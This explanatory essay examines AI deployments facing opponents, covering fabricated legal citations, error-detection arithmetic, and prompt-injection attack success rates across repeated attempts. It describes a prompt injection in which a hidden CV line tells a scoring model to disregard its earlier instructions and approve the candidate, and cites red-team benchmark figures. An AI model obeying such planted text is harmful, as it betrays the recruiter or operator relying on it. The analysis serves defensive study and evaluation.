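# Deploying AI where an opponent actively hunts for its errors

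## What makes a deployment adversarial

Companies, courts, public agencies and police forces use AI systems to write documents, decide claims, review records and operate other software, and all of these systems make mistakes. How much a mistake matters depends partly on whether the person who finds it wants the work to be right or stands to gain if it is wrong. Engineers in cryptography and computer security have worked for decades against people who profit from failures, and the same problem now comes up wherever AI output enters a dispute.

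An associate at a law firm might have an AI system draft a memorandum of law, which sets out for a court the authorities behind a request. The draft cites thirty cases and gets one wrong. A colleague reads it first. If the citation looks odd to her, she looks it up and corrects it, and the firm loses ten minutes. If she misses it, nothing happens until the firm files the memorandum. Opposing counsel then reads the same text, but his client is paying him to find what is wrong with it, so he looks up all thirty citations and tells the judge about the bad one. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for AI errors that the rival firm Boies Schiller Flexner had caught in a filing (Insurance Journal, 2026).

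An AI deployment is *adversarial* when some party gains by finding, exposing or causing the AI's errors. That party is the *opponent*, such as opposing counsel, a denied claimant, an auditor or an attacker. A deployment is *cooperative* when everyone who handles the output wants it to be correct and will fix any errors they notice, even if some of them check it carelessly, like a colleague who skims a draft. Both definitions concern the people around the system, so the same model with the same error rate can be used in either kind of deployment.

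The distinction is older than modern AI. Anderson and Needham drew it for cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify one another, in *Programming Satan's Computer*. An ordinary program has to survive Murphy's law, or random failures. A protocol has to survive a hostile party who controls the network and can make it give wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, added that such an adversary does this repeatedly. The protocols were two to five messages long and specialists had studied them closely, yet one serious flaw went unnoticed for twelve years and another for seventeen. Going a long time without finding an error is therefore fairly weak evidence that none exists.

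### Inspecting outputs and choosing inputs

Some opponents search existing outputs for mistakes that the system made in ordinary use and that they did nothing to cause. *Litigating in the Age of AI* (Bryton and Cardin, 2026) advises litigators to look up every authority the other side cites, check that each quotation exists and appears in the context claimed for it, and use any error to challenge the other side's credibility. The easiest error to catch is a *fabricated citation*, a reference to a case, article or quotation that does not exist. It can be confirmed in minutes with a legal database, and it is hard to defend as a difference of opinion. Bryton and Cardin also warn that newer tools cite real cases and copy local drafting style. The errors in these drafts are more likely to be precedents that do not support the point, and finding those takes a reader who knows the law.

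In a lawsuit, an opponent can examine more than the filed document. During *discovery*, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents and information. U.S. Courts' *Discovery* lists the usual tools, including depositions (sworn questioning before trial), written questions and requests for documents. Bryton and Cardin suggest asking whether an opponent used generative AI to draft particular submissions, and whether it uploaded client documents to outside platforms. The federal rule, *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, limits discovery to material that is relevant, free of legal privilege and proportionate to the needs of the case. It ordinarily protects papers that a party prepared for the litigation itself, unless the other side shows a substantial need for them and could not get the equivalent without undue hardship. So opposing counsel normally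 cannot obtain a draft memorandum that stays inside the firm, but can inspect it once it is filed.

Other opponents choose inputs that will make the system fail. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) stresses that an input counts as one solely because an adversary supplied it, so it need not look strange or have any other special property. With language models, the most common version is *prompt injection*, in which an outsider places text in material the AI reads to make it follow the outsider's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. Without tampering with the recruiter's system, a candidate hides a line in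 his CV telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve him for interview. A language model processes its operator's instructions and the candidate's CV as a single run of tokens (fragments of text), with no built-in boundary between them, and David C thinks it quite possible that developers will never fully fix this weakness. Attacks on AI agents, which can send email or spend money, exploit it too.

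An opponent who chooses inputs still works under constraints. Gilmer and colleagues ask whether the attacker can pick the starting material or must work with what ordinary use provides, and how much he may alter it. In one of their examples, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but he can visibly change the video by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and his viewers will not mind. The job candidate can also make visible changes, as long as a human recruiter would still accept the result as a CV.

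How to interpret an error rate depends on what the opponent does. An opponent who chooses the system's inputs changes the rate itself, while one who only inspects its outputs changes what happens after an error.

### What sets the strength of the pressure

How adversarial a deployment is depends on more than whether an opponent exists. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities, access, and knowledge of the system. In the wider range of disputes that AI output now enters, four factors matter most.

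One factor is the opponent's motive, meaning what he gains from an error and how badly he wants it. Another is his access to the system. At the low end, he sees only the finished decision. With more access, he can read drafts and logs, or submit his own inputs and watch the results. NIST uses "black-box" for an attacker with little or no knowledge of the system, who may still be able to send it queries, and "white-box" for one who knows its training data and design. A third factor is the *attempt budget*, the number of tries an opponent can make against one target. Finally, there has to be a forum that rewards finding an error, such as a court, an appeals body, an audit office or a market for stolen data. Without one, a person who finds an error has little more than a grievance. Courts can reward the finder directly. In the case behind Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered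 To Pay $39K*, a New York federal judge imposed case-ending sanctions over a lawyer's false AI citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them.

| Setting | Motive | Access | Attempt budget | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation | Winning the case | Everything filed, plus whatever discovery yields | As many hours of checking as the client will fund | Court |
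| Audits | Producing findings, which is the auditor's job | Records, and often staff and logs, by right | A sample, limited by time and staff | Audit office or regulator |
| Benefit claims | Getting the payment | Often just the decision letter and the claimant's own file | One or a few appeals, with deadlines | Appeals body |
| Security | Money, data or disruption | Anything from a public web page to stolen code | Often thousands of automated tries | Market for stolen data, or a ransom |

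The values in the table are typical, and individual cases can differ widely. A small claimant in court, for example, may not have the money to check anything. Still, the table suggests why motive alone is a poor guide to how much pressure a system will face. A person who has lost a disability payment, or whose insurer has denied a claim, may want the decision overturned more than any litigator wants to win a motion. But she sees little of how the agency or insurer reached it and gets few chances to contest it, so the system can face little pressure despite her desperation.

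### One output, several readers

An AI-written police report can have both cooperative and hostile readers. Axon's Draft One writes a report from the audio of an officer's body-worn camera. The officer is supposed to correct the text, sign a statement that he has reviewed it, and paste it into the official record. He is a cooperative reader, but he is sometimes in a hurry. A prosecutor then relies on the report, and a defence lawyer looks for anything in it that will help her client. In September 2024 the prosecutor's office for King County, which includes Seattle, told local police that it would not accept AI-written reports. GeekWire published part of the memo, which described an "otherwise excellent" report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

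An officer proofreading his own report can delete that line, but once he has certified the report, the line can be used to challenge his honesty. The prosecutors' memo, as quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*, warned of "Brady" consequences, a reference to the prosecution's duty to give the defence evidence that undermines a police witness. It added that the officer would have no way to prove the error was an oversight and not a lie. The prosecutors were on the same side as the police, but they were reading the reports as the defence would.

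How much the defence can do with such a report depends on what it can inspect, and that can change while the software stays the same. EFF, a digital-rights group that campaigns against AI-written police reports, found that Draft One keeps no copy of its first draft, so nobody can later tell which words came from the software and which from the officer. An Axon product manager had said this was by design, because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices. California then passed S.B. 524, which requires police departments to keep the first draft. According to EFF, the law is meant to let judges, defence attorneys and auditors see who wrote what. It doesn't change the model's error rate, but it makes the deployment more adversarial because the opponent has more to inspect.

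A deployment can therefore be more or less adversarial. Opponents also differ in which errors they care about. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on attacks on machine learning, points out that an attacker's interests aren't necessarily the exact opposite of the defender's. For example, a man trying to get past a face-recognition lock needs the system to mistake him for someone allowed in, so it doesn't help him to be mistaken for another stranger.

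Disputes work the same way. A claimant who was overpaid by mistake has no reason to appeal, and opposing counsel who notices a mistaken concession in a memorandum will probably keep quiet about it. Opponents therefore reveal a skewed sample of errors, and an organisation that learns about its system only from complaints will hear mainly about mistakes that hurt the people complaining. Auditors are harder to classify, because an internal auditor who reports problems so that her employer can fix them is close to a colleague, while an outside inspector whose standing depends on what he finds is closer to opposing counsel.

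### Average case and worst case

*Average-case* performance is how well a system does on the inputs it gets in ordinary use. *Worst-case* performance is how well it does on the most damaging input an opponent can supply. The two can differ greatly. Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while its central computers were busy overnight. It stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, where the machine could check it against what the customer typed. But nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the other person's money. A test on a million honest withdrawals would not have revealed this flaw, even though the altered card exploited it every time.

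Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a score, test an AI system on inputs that no opponent has chosen. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) observes that evaluations of AI agents centre on the mean success rate. That rate cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on a few particular tasks from one that fails equally often at random. An opponent who chooses the inputs would much prefer the first agent, since he can find a task it fails and use it repeatedly. The paper proposes twelve further measures, including the consistency of an agent's results over repeated runs. An agent gets full marks for consistency on a task it fails every time. The paper covers natural variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, and for that purpose the measure is sensible, because an operator who knows which tasks an agent always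 fails can route them elsewhere.

*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, gives an idea of the size of the gap. Its grammar test uses sentences that at least two of five AI models on a selection panel got wrong. Scores are correlations, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Some leading models scored close to chance on the selected sentences, but between 0.68 and 0.94 on 541 more typical ones. GPT-5.4's scores on the two sets differed by 0.84. The scores on the typical set are a little generous, because it excluded every sentence that more than one panel model got wrong. But the comparison also understates what an opponent could do, because the benchmark picked its hard sentences from a pool, whereas an attacker can keep rewriting a sentence until one particular model gets it wrong.

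Research on hostile inputs also leaves a gap. NIST excludes ordinary inaccuracy from its classification of attacks, and Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their study of reliability. Neither covers opposing counsel who finds a fabricated citation, because he is a hostile reader but the error is an ordinary mistake that he did nothing to cause.

Three quantities cover both ways of working. The *error rate*, p, is the chance that one output, claim or decision is wrong, averaged over ordinary use. A benchmark score estimates it if the test tasks resemble the real ones. The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that an existing error is found by someone who will act on it. It depends on the readers as well as the error, and a high value helps when the finder is a colleague who will repair the mistake but hurts when he is an opponent who will use it. In the memorandum example, the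 colleague's d affects how many errors reach the court, and opposing counsel's d affects how many of those the judge hears about. The *attempt budget*, k, is the number of tries an opponent can make. It matters most where he chooses the inputs, because he may lose almost nothing when a try fails. His chances are then measured by the *attack success rate*, the share of targets on which an attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts, and not by p, because his inputs are not drawn from ordinary use.

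## How repeated search turns a low error rate into a likely failure

Suppose an AI system drafts a legal brief with 40 checkable claims, such as citations and quotations, and each claim has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. If opposing counsel checks all 40 and catches every error, the chance of finding at least one is about 18%.

A claim hurts the firm only if it is wrong and the opponent finds out, and the chance of both is the error rate times the detection probability, pd. A single claim therefore gets through safely with probability 1 − pd. If the claims are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, all n of them get through with probability (1 − pd)^n. The chance of at least one found error is the remainder:

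1 − (1 − pd)^n

For the brief, p is 0.005, d is 1 and n is 40, so the chance that the opponent finds at least one error is 1 − 0.995^40, or 0.18. The product npd gives the average number of errors found per brief, which is 0.2. This is slightly higher than 0.18 because a few briefs contain more than one error. If a firm files four such briefs, the chance that an opponent finds at least one error rises to 55%.

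By the same formula, a large enough volume of decisions makes up for weak opponents. An agency that decides 10,000 benefit claims with an error rate of 0.5% gets about 50 of them wrong. If someone competent checked every decision, they would almost certainly find at least one of those errors. Most decisions get far less scrutiny, but even if only one wrong decision in a hundred reaches a person who recognises the error and contests it, so that d is 1%, the chance of at least one found error is still 39%. If d rises to 10%, the chance is over 99%.

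Errors in real documents may well cluster, which would break the formula's assumption that they are independent. A model might be unreliable in one area of law and make many errors in a brief on it. In an extreme case, one brief in 50 has a 25% error rate, or about ten errors, and the other 49 have none. The average is still 0.5% over all claims and 0.2 errors per brief, but the chance that a given brief contains any error falls from 18% to 2%. So the average error rate alone doesn't determine how often an opponent will find an error, and the formula can greatly overstate the chance that a single document contains one.

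### Many attempts on one target

Opposing counsel has only one brief to search for errors, but an attacker who chooses the system's inputs can keep trying new ones against the same target. A target here means a system doing a particular job, such as an AI agent that summarises someone's email, together with the harmful act the attacker wants from it. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k, which is the earlier formula with attempts in place of claims.

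Published test results provide a good check on the arithmetic of repeated attempts, though they no longer describe what leading models can withstand. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported figures from the security firm Gray Swan for the model, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A single strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time. The attacker's success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%.

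If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, attacks would succeed against 38% of targets within ten attempts, which is close to the observed share. Within a hundred attempts, they would succeed against 99% of targets, but in fact they failed against more than a third.

The most likely explanation is that targets differ. If 63% of them can be broken, each with a chance of about 7.5% per attempt, and the other 37% can't be, then one attempt on a random target succeeds 0.63 × 7.5%, or about 4.7%, of the time. After ten attempts on each target, the attacker has broken 54% of the breakable ones, or 34% of all targets. After a hundred, he has broken practically all the breakable ones, and his overall success rate can't rise above 63% because the rest can't be broken.

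| Attempts | Published rate | All targets alike | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The two groups are an illustration, not a finding of the benchmark. Two adjustable numbers can fit three data points fairly easily, and other explanations would fit them about as well. The breakable targets might range from very weak to quite strong, in which case the success rate would keep rising slowly after a hundred attempts instead of leveling off. Or the attempts might be similar, so that when one fails, the next few probably fail too.

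Differences between targets always push the many-attempt rate below the simple formula's result, because raising the chance of success per attempt has diminishing returns. An attacker with a 5% chance per try succeeds within ten tries 40% of the time. Doubling the chance to 10% raises that to only 65%, because more of the tries go to targets that are already broken. An attacker therefore breaks fewer targets in a mix of weak and strong ones than among the same number of average ones. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. If each target's own rate stays fixed, the many-attempt rate is at least the single-attempt rate and at most the simple formula's result.

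The success rate on a target can rise, though, because a capable attacker learns from his failures. Suppose his chance is 1% on the first try and rises by one percentage point after each failure. Within ten tries he succeeds 43% of the time, while the formula with a constant 1% would give under 10%. Differences between targets make the formula's estimate too high and learning makes it too low, so the only reliable way to find the success rate over a hundred attempts is to have someone make them.

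The 99% figure is correct for an attacker who makes one attempt on each of a hundred randomly chosen targets and needs only one success, provided the results are independent. He doesn't use up his attempts on a single target that may be unbreakable. A company with a hundred different systems, any of which would give an intruder what he wants, therefore faces something closer to the formula. A company whose single most valuable system is under attack should look at the rate for repeated attempts on one target. Copies of one system may all fall to the same attack or all resist it. In the Claude Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which can compromise every agent that summarises it.

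### How unevenly the successes fall

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July 2026, contains better evidence that targets differ in difficulty. For several kinds of work, it reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of test scenarios in which at least one did. If all scenarios were equally hard, the first figure would predict the second. The table compares the predicted and reported numbers of scenarios for Opus 5 with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before acting, and without added safeguards.

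| Kind of work | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if all were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | about 27 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | about 9 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | about 40 |

The middle row is close to a pure case of two groups. About 15 of the attackers' 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the success rate was roughly 7.5%. The 2,600 attempts in the other thirteen scenarios all failed. An operator who read only the 0.54% average would expect a small risk everywhere and miss the one scenario where an attacker would succeed within ten tries more often than not.

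Two hundred failed attempts don't prove that a scenario is unbreakable. If one attempt in a thousand would work, the chance of seeing no success in 200 is still 82%. The difference between a very low success rate and zero matters little to an attacker with ten tries but a great deal to one with ten thousand. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that blocking it in specific cases is getting much better. If that is right, most of the scenarios that withstood every attempt would just take longer to break, and dividing scenarios into breakable and unbreakable is only an approximation that holds up to some number of attempts.

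The success rate of repeated attacks also flattened for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. VentureBeat reported that in a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, attackers succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If all targets had been equally vulnerable, the rate would have passed 78.6% at the eighth attempt. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed.

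### Later models

The Opus 5 card also includes results from a newer benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several model developers. It consists of 1,130 attacks that people devised in a competition against other models. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with a single attempt and in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if all targets were alike |
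|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Rounding could explain some of the difference in the first row, but not all of it. Even 0.15%, the lowest figure that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2% after 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula is off by nearly a factor of two, which suggests that the successful attacks on it were concentrated in fewer scenarios.

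A single attack attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 on Opus 5. Among other models on the same test, the attack success rate at 15 attempts was 2.6% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 5.9% for its Sonnet 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also gives 2.8% for Fable 5. The lowest rate outside Anthropic was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark. The rate was 20.8% for GPT-5.5, and 30.4% and 43.9% for two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna.

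Anthropic published this comparison of its own product with its rivals', and the test conditions differed. It tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included some. Any effect should have favoured the rivals. The attacks also differ from those used on Opus 4.5, so the drop from 33.6% at ten attempts to 2.0% at fifteen reflects both a better model and a different test.

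Later results are harder to compare on the same scale. By September 2026 the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Anthropic called Fable 5.1 its most robust model to date on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reported that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. Rates are clearly falling. But even a 0.2% chance of success per attempt is still two-fifths of the error rate in the imaginary brief, and attackers can often make far more than 40 attempts.

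### Why the number of attempts changes the ranking

A buyer who compares two systems by their single-attempt failure rates may pick the wrong one. Suppose each attack on system A has a 1% chance of success, whatever the target. Attacks on system B succeed half the time on one target in ten and never on the rest. B's single-attempt failure rate is therefore 5%, five times A's. But after a hundred attempts on each target, the attacker has broken 63% of A's targets and 10% of B's. B is the safer system from the eleventh attempt onward, so the better choice depends on how persistent the opponent is.

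B's owner can also route the weak tenth of jobs elsewhere if he finds it before an attacker does, but A's owner can't do this because A has no weak tenth.

Real systems sometimes show this kind of reversal. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 operating a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded on 7.14% of attempts with extended thinking on and 6.21% with it off. Yet they succeeded at least once in 7 of the 14 scenarios with it on and 9 with it off. Turning thinking off therefore made the model slightly safer per attempt but less safe per scenario. A gap of two scenarios out of 14 could easily be luck, so this is weak evidence about extended thinking, but it shows that the two measures can rank the same settings differently.

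The Opus 5 results for coding and browsing differ more sharply. Attempts succeeded almost seven times as often in browsing as in coding, yet attackers broke 33% of the coding scenarios and only 9% of the browsing ones. Much of that reversal comes from attackers having 200 tries at each coding scenario and ten at each browsing one, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

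On the Gray Swan benchmark, by contrast, the three models in the table above rank in the same order at 1 and 15 attempts. Rankings can also shift for reasons unrelated to persistence. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against attackers who adapted to their target, but did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

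### What limits the number of attempts

Attackers in these tests have an easier time than most real ones. Anthropic points out that an outsider usually doesn't know the exact system he is attacking, and that every further attempt makes it likelier that someone will notice him. Being noticed can matter as much as the system's own resistance. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure carries a probability c that the defender spots the attacker and shuts him out for good. If he keeps going until one or the other happens, he wins with probability

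s / (s + c − sc)

If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of succeeding (s) and the defender has a 1% chance of noticing each failure (c), the attacker has a 17% chance of succeeding before being noticed. Raising c to 10% cuts that chance to 2%, even though the AI system itself is no stronger. If nobody is watching, c is zero, and the attacker eventually gets through any target where s is above zero.

An opponent can inspect a finished document repeatedly without alerting anyone, as when opposing counsel looks up the same citation five times. Denied claimants get very few tries, so a benefits agency's risk comes almost entirely from the 10,000 decisions it makes rather than from repeated attempts by any one claimant.

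If an attacker isn't caught, the number of attempts he can make is roughly what he is willing to spend divided by the price of each attempt. If $100 buys ten attempts and the price falls by 90%, the same money buys a hundred. On the figures for Opus 4.5, that would have raised his success rate from 34% to 63% without any change in the model. Automation lowers the price. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one such tool, a model the company trained to search for weaknesses in its other models because existing methods could not keep up. OpenAI built it to fix the weaknesses before release, but an attacker with a comparable tool would also get cheap attempts.

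Cheaper search also helps an opponent who only reads. If opposing counsel can afford to check ten of the brief's 40 claims, picked at random, d is 25% and his chance of finding an error is about 5%. If software lets him check all 40 for the same money, his chance returns to 18%.

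## Fabricated citations before friendly and hostile readers

Researchers can't measure how often readers catch errors without knowing which outputs were wrong, and for most AI output nobody knows. Fabricated citations are an exception, because a cited work either exists or doesn't, and software can check millions of citations. Fabricated citations also appear both in scientific papers, where nearly everyone who handles the reference list wants it to be right, and in court briefs, which go straight to an opposing lawyer whose client wants them to fail.

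### In scientific papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, an archive of published journal articles. Software extracted the title of each cited work and searched for it in two large scholarly databases, finding matches for 95.1% of the references. A language model then set aside entries that weren't academic works and corrected badly extracted titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. A Google Scholar search found some of the rest.

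Some of the references still unmatched at the end were real works that the databases had missed, and others had formatting problems, so Zhao and colleagues didn't try to judge individual references. The unmatched share had been roughly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They took that level as the normal rate of mistakes and failed matches, and counted only the excess as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections took in 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025.

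This method would overcount fabricated citations if authors had started citing more real but obscure works after 2022. However, the excess on arXiv was larger in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use, which a change in citing habits wouldn't easily explain. The estimate leaves out real works cited for claims they don't make, which Zhao and colleagues think are more common than fabricated citations.

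Moderators and journals caught few of these references before publication. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found that nonexistent references were 4.5 times as common in them as in accepted manuscripts. But they estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references still got past the moderators. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably stopped most of the rest by rejecting papers for other problems. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published journal versions, which still contained 85.3% of the hallucinated references. That sample excludes any papers that journals rejected because of fake references.

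The detection probability d was about 21% for arXiv's moderators and about 15% for the whole process between a preprint and its journal version, including peer review and the authors' revisions.

A second audit, published by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* in 2026, covered only biomedical papers. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. These figures come from the summary in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026).

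Both audits found that the problem is growing quickly, but their estimates of its size differ. The *Lancet* figures for 2025 work out to roughly 0.008% of the references that Topaz and colleagues could check, about a thirtieth of the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for the same archive. Much of the gap probably comes from the methods. The *Lancet* team checked only references with a standard identifying number and confirmed individual fakes instead of estimating an excess. A made-up reference may have no such number, so the *Lancet* count is best read as a minimum.

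Automatic checking can also flag real references as fabricated. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examines a claim that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of language-model research were fabricated. Checking the surveys' source files reduced the rate to about 0.14%, because faulty extraction and classification had produced nearly all the supposed fakes.

Scientists can find fabricated references when they are assigned to look for them. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at ACL 2026, a major conference on language technology, found citations to nonexistent literature in more than 100 papers that reviewers had already accepted. Reviewers normally have little reason to look up fifty references, because they are neither harmed by a fake one nor rewarded for finding it. The fake reference then stays in the record, where other authors copy it. Zhao and colleagues found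 a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that appear there only because other papers cite them, which will make later lookups less reliable.

### From Mata to a default judgment

*Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline, made fabricated citations notorious in court. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, records that the injured man's lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the injured man's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined those lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Other courts have often repeated his statement that "a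 fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

The lawyers in *Mata* got into worse trouble for defending the fake citations than for filing them, and the same thing happened on a larger scale in a New York trademark suit, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. Federal judge Katherine Polk Failla recounts that on June 20, 2025, Affable Avenue's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims against his client. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited were fake. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of the errors, including at least thirteen nonexistent cases and eight real ones that didn't contain the words Feldman had quoted.

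With that many fakes, MacMull didn't need to be thorough. If he had looked up five of the 60 cases at random, he would have had about a three in four chance of finding at least one fake.

MacMull gave Feldman a day to withdraw the brief and tell the court, and then another day. Feldman asked him to check a replacement brief for errors, but MacMull refused. On June 26 he reported the matter to the judge. In his written explanation to her, Feldman attributed a quotation to the *Mata* ruling that came from a law firm's article about it. This time the judge found the error herself. Feldman then submitted a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case, which MacMull also reported.

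In February 2026 Failla struck Affable's filings and entered a default judgment, so the client lost the case because of its lawyer's conduct. She wrote that she objected to Feldman knowingly using unreliable methods, refusing to verify his citations, and refusing to admit what he had done afterwards, not to AI itself. She also allowed MacMull to apply for his fees. In October 2026 she set the amount at nearly $39,000 and, according to Law360, noted that Feldman had given the lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

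MacMull doesn't quite fit the role of opponent. His client was also a defendant seeking dismissal, so a default judgment against Affable helped the plaintiffs, not him. At first he treated Feldman much like a colleague, pointing out the errors privately and giving him time to fix them. The plaintiffs had far more to gain, but they weren't the ones who alerted the judge. The later fee award repaid MacMull for work he had already done.

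### How courts pay lawyers to look

An award like MacMull's makes it cheaper to check an opponent's citations, because the other side may end up paying for the work. Courts have also begun to withhold money from lawyers who don't check. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025, 21 of the 23 quotations in the appellant's opening brief were false. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* reports that the court fined the lawyer $10,000 and found the appeal frivolous. The court might normally then have ordered him to pay the winners' legal fees, but it declined because they hadn't reported the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them only from the court.

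Those false quotations were very easy to find. Only two of the 23 quotations were genuine, so checking any three would have exposed a false one. The winning lawyers had a motive to find them, full access to the brief and a court where exposing them would have helped their case. They still missed them, most likely because nobody looked. So d for a hostile reader depends on the chance that he checks a given citation and the chance that he recognises the problem when he does. In *Noland*, the chance of recognition was close to 100%, but the lawyers missed the false quotations because the chance of checking was close to zero.

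Lawyers are more likely to check the other side's citations if courts refuse them fees for missing fabricated ones. Suppose a client has spent $40,000 defending a frivolous appeal and expects to recover it, but will lose it if the lawyer overlooks fabricated citations. If checking costs $500 and the lawyer would find any fakes, the check is worth paying for whenever the chance that the brief contains them is above 1.25%. Awarding fees for finding fakes gives a weaker incentive, because it pays for the hours spent on a successful search but not for the many searches that find nothing wrong. The effect on the case itself is usually a larger benefit of finding fakes than the fee award, as the plaintiffs in *Flycatcher* discovered.

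A party whose lawyer doesn't check the other side's citations can also lose the right to challenge them on appeal. ABA Journal describes a California custody dispute over a dog between Joan Pablo Torres Campos and his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz. Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. Torres's lawyer replied without noticing, then drafted a proposed order that cited the same cases as real, and the trial judge adopted it. Torres appealed, arguing that the judge had relied on cases that didn't exist. In March 2026 the appeals court agreed that this was an error but held that Torres had forfeited the point because his own lawyer had put the cases in the order.

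Courts are starting to create a duty to check the other side's citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't looked up his opponent's cases, and said lawyers must do at least a basic check of what the other side cites. It didn't punish him, since his own citations were real. The rules judges usually cite in these cases concern what a lawyer himself signs or tells the court. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told ABA Journal that penalising lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope", but he accepts that a court disappointed in a lawyer's diligence may deny that lawyer's requests.

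*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that when the person filing a brief doesn't check its citations, the job passes to opposing counsel, law clerks and judges, all of whom courts regard as badly placed to do it. Requiring opposing counsel to check also raises a question of fairness, because their side pays for the other's carelessness unless it recovers its fees.

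Rewards for exposing an opponent's errors work poorly when both sides have something to hide. *A Pox On Everyone's House* (Embry, 2026) reports that both sides in a Mississippi case cited nonexistent cases, and that the court disqualified all four attorneys in June 2026. A lawyer who knows or suspects that his own brief contains fake citations has good reason not to challenge his opponent's.

### Why the court counts give no detection rate

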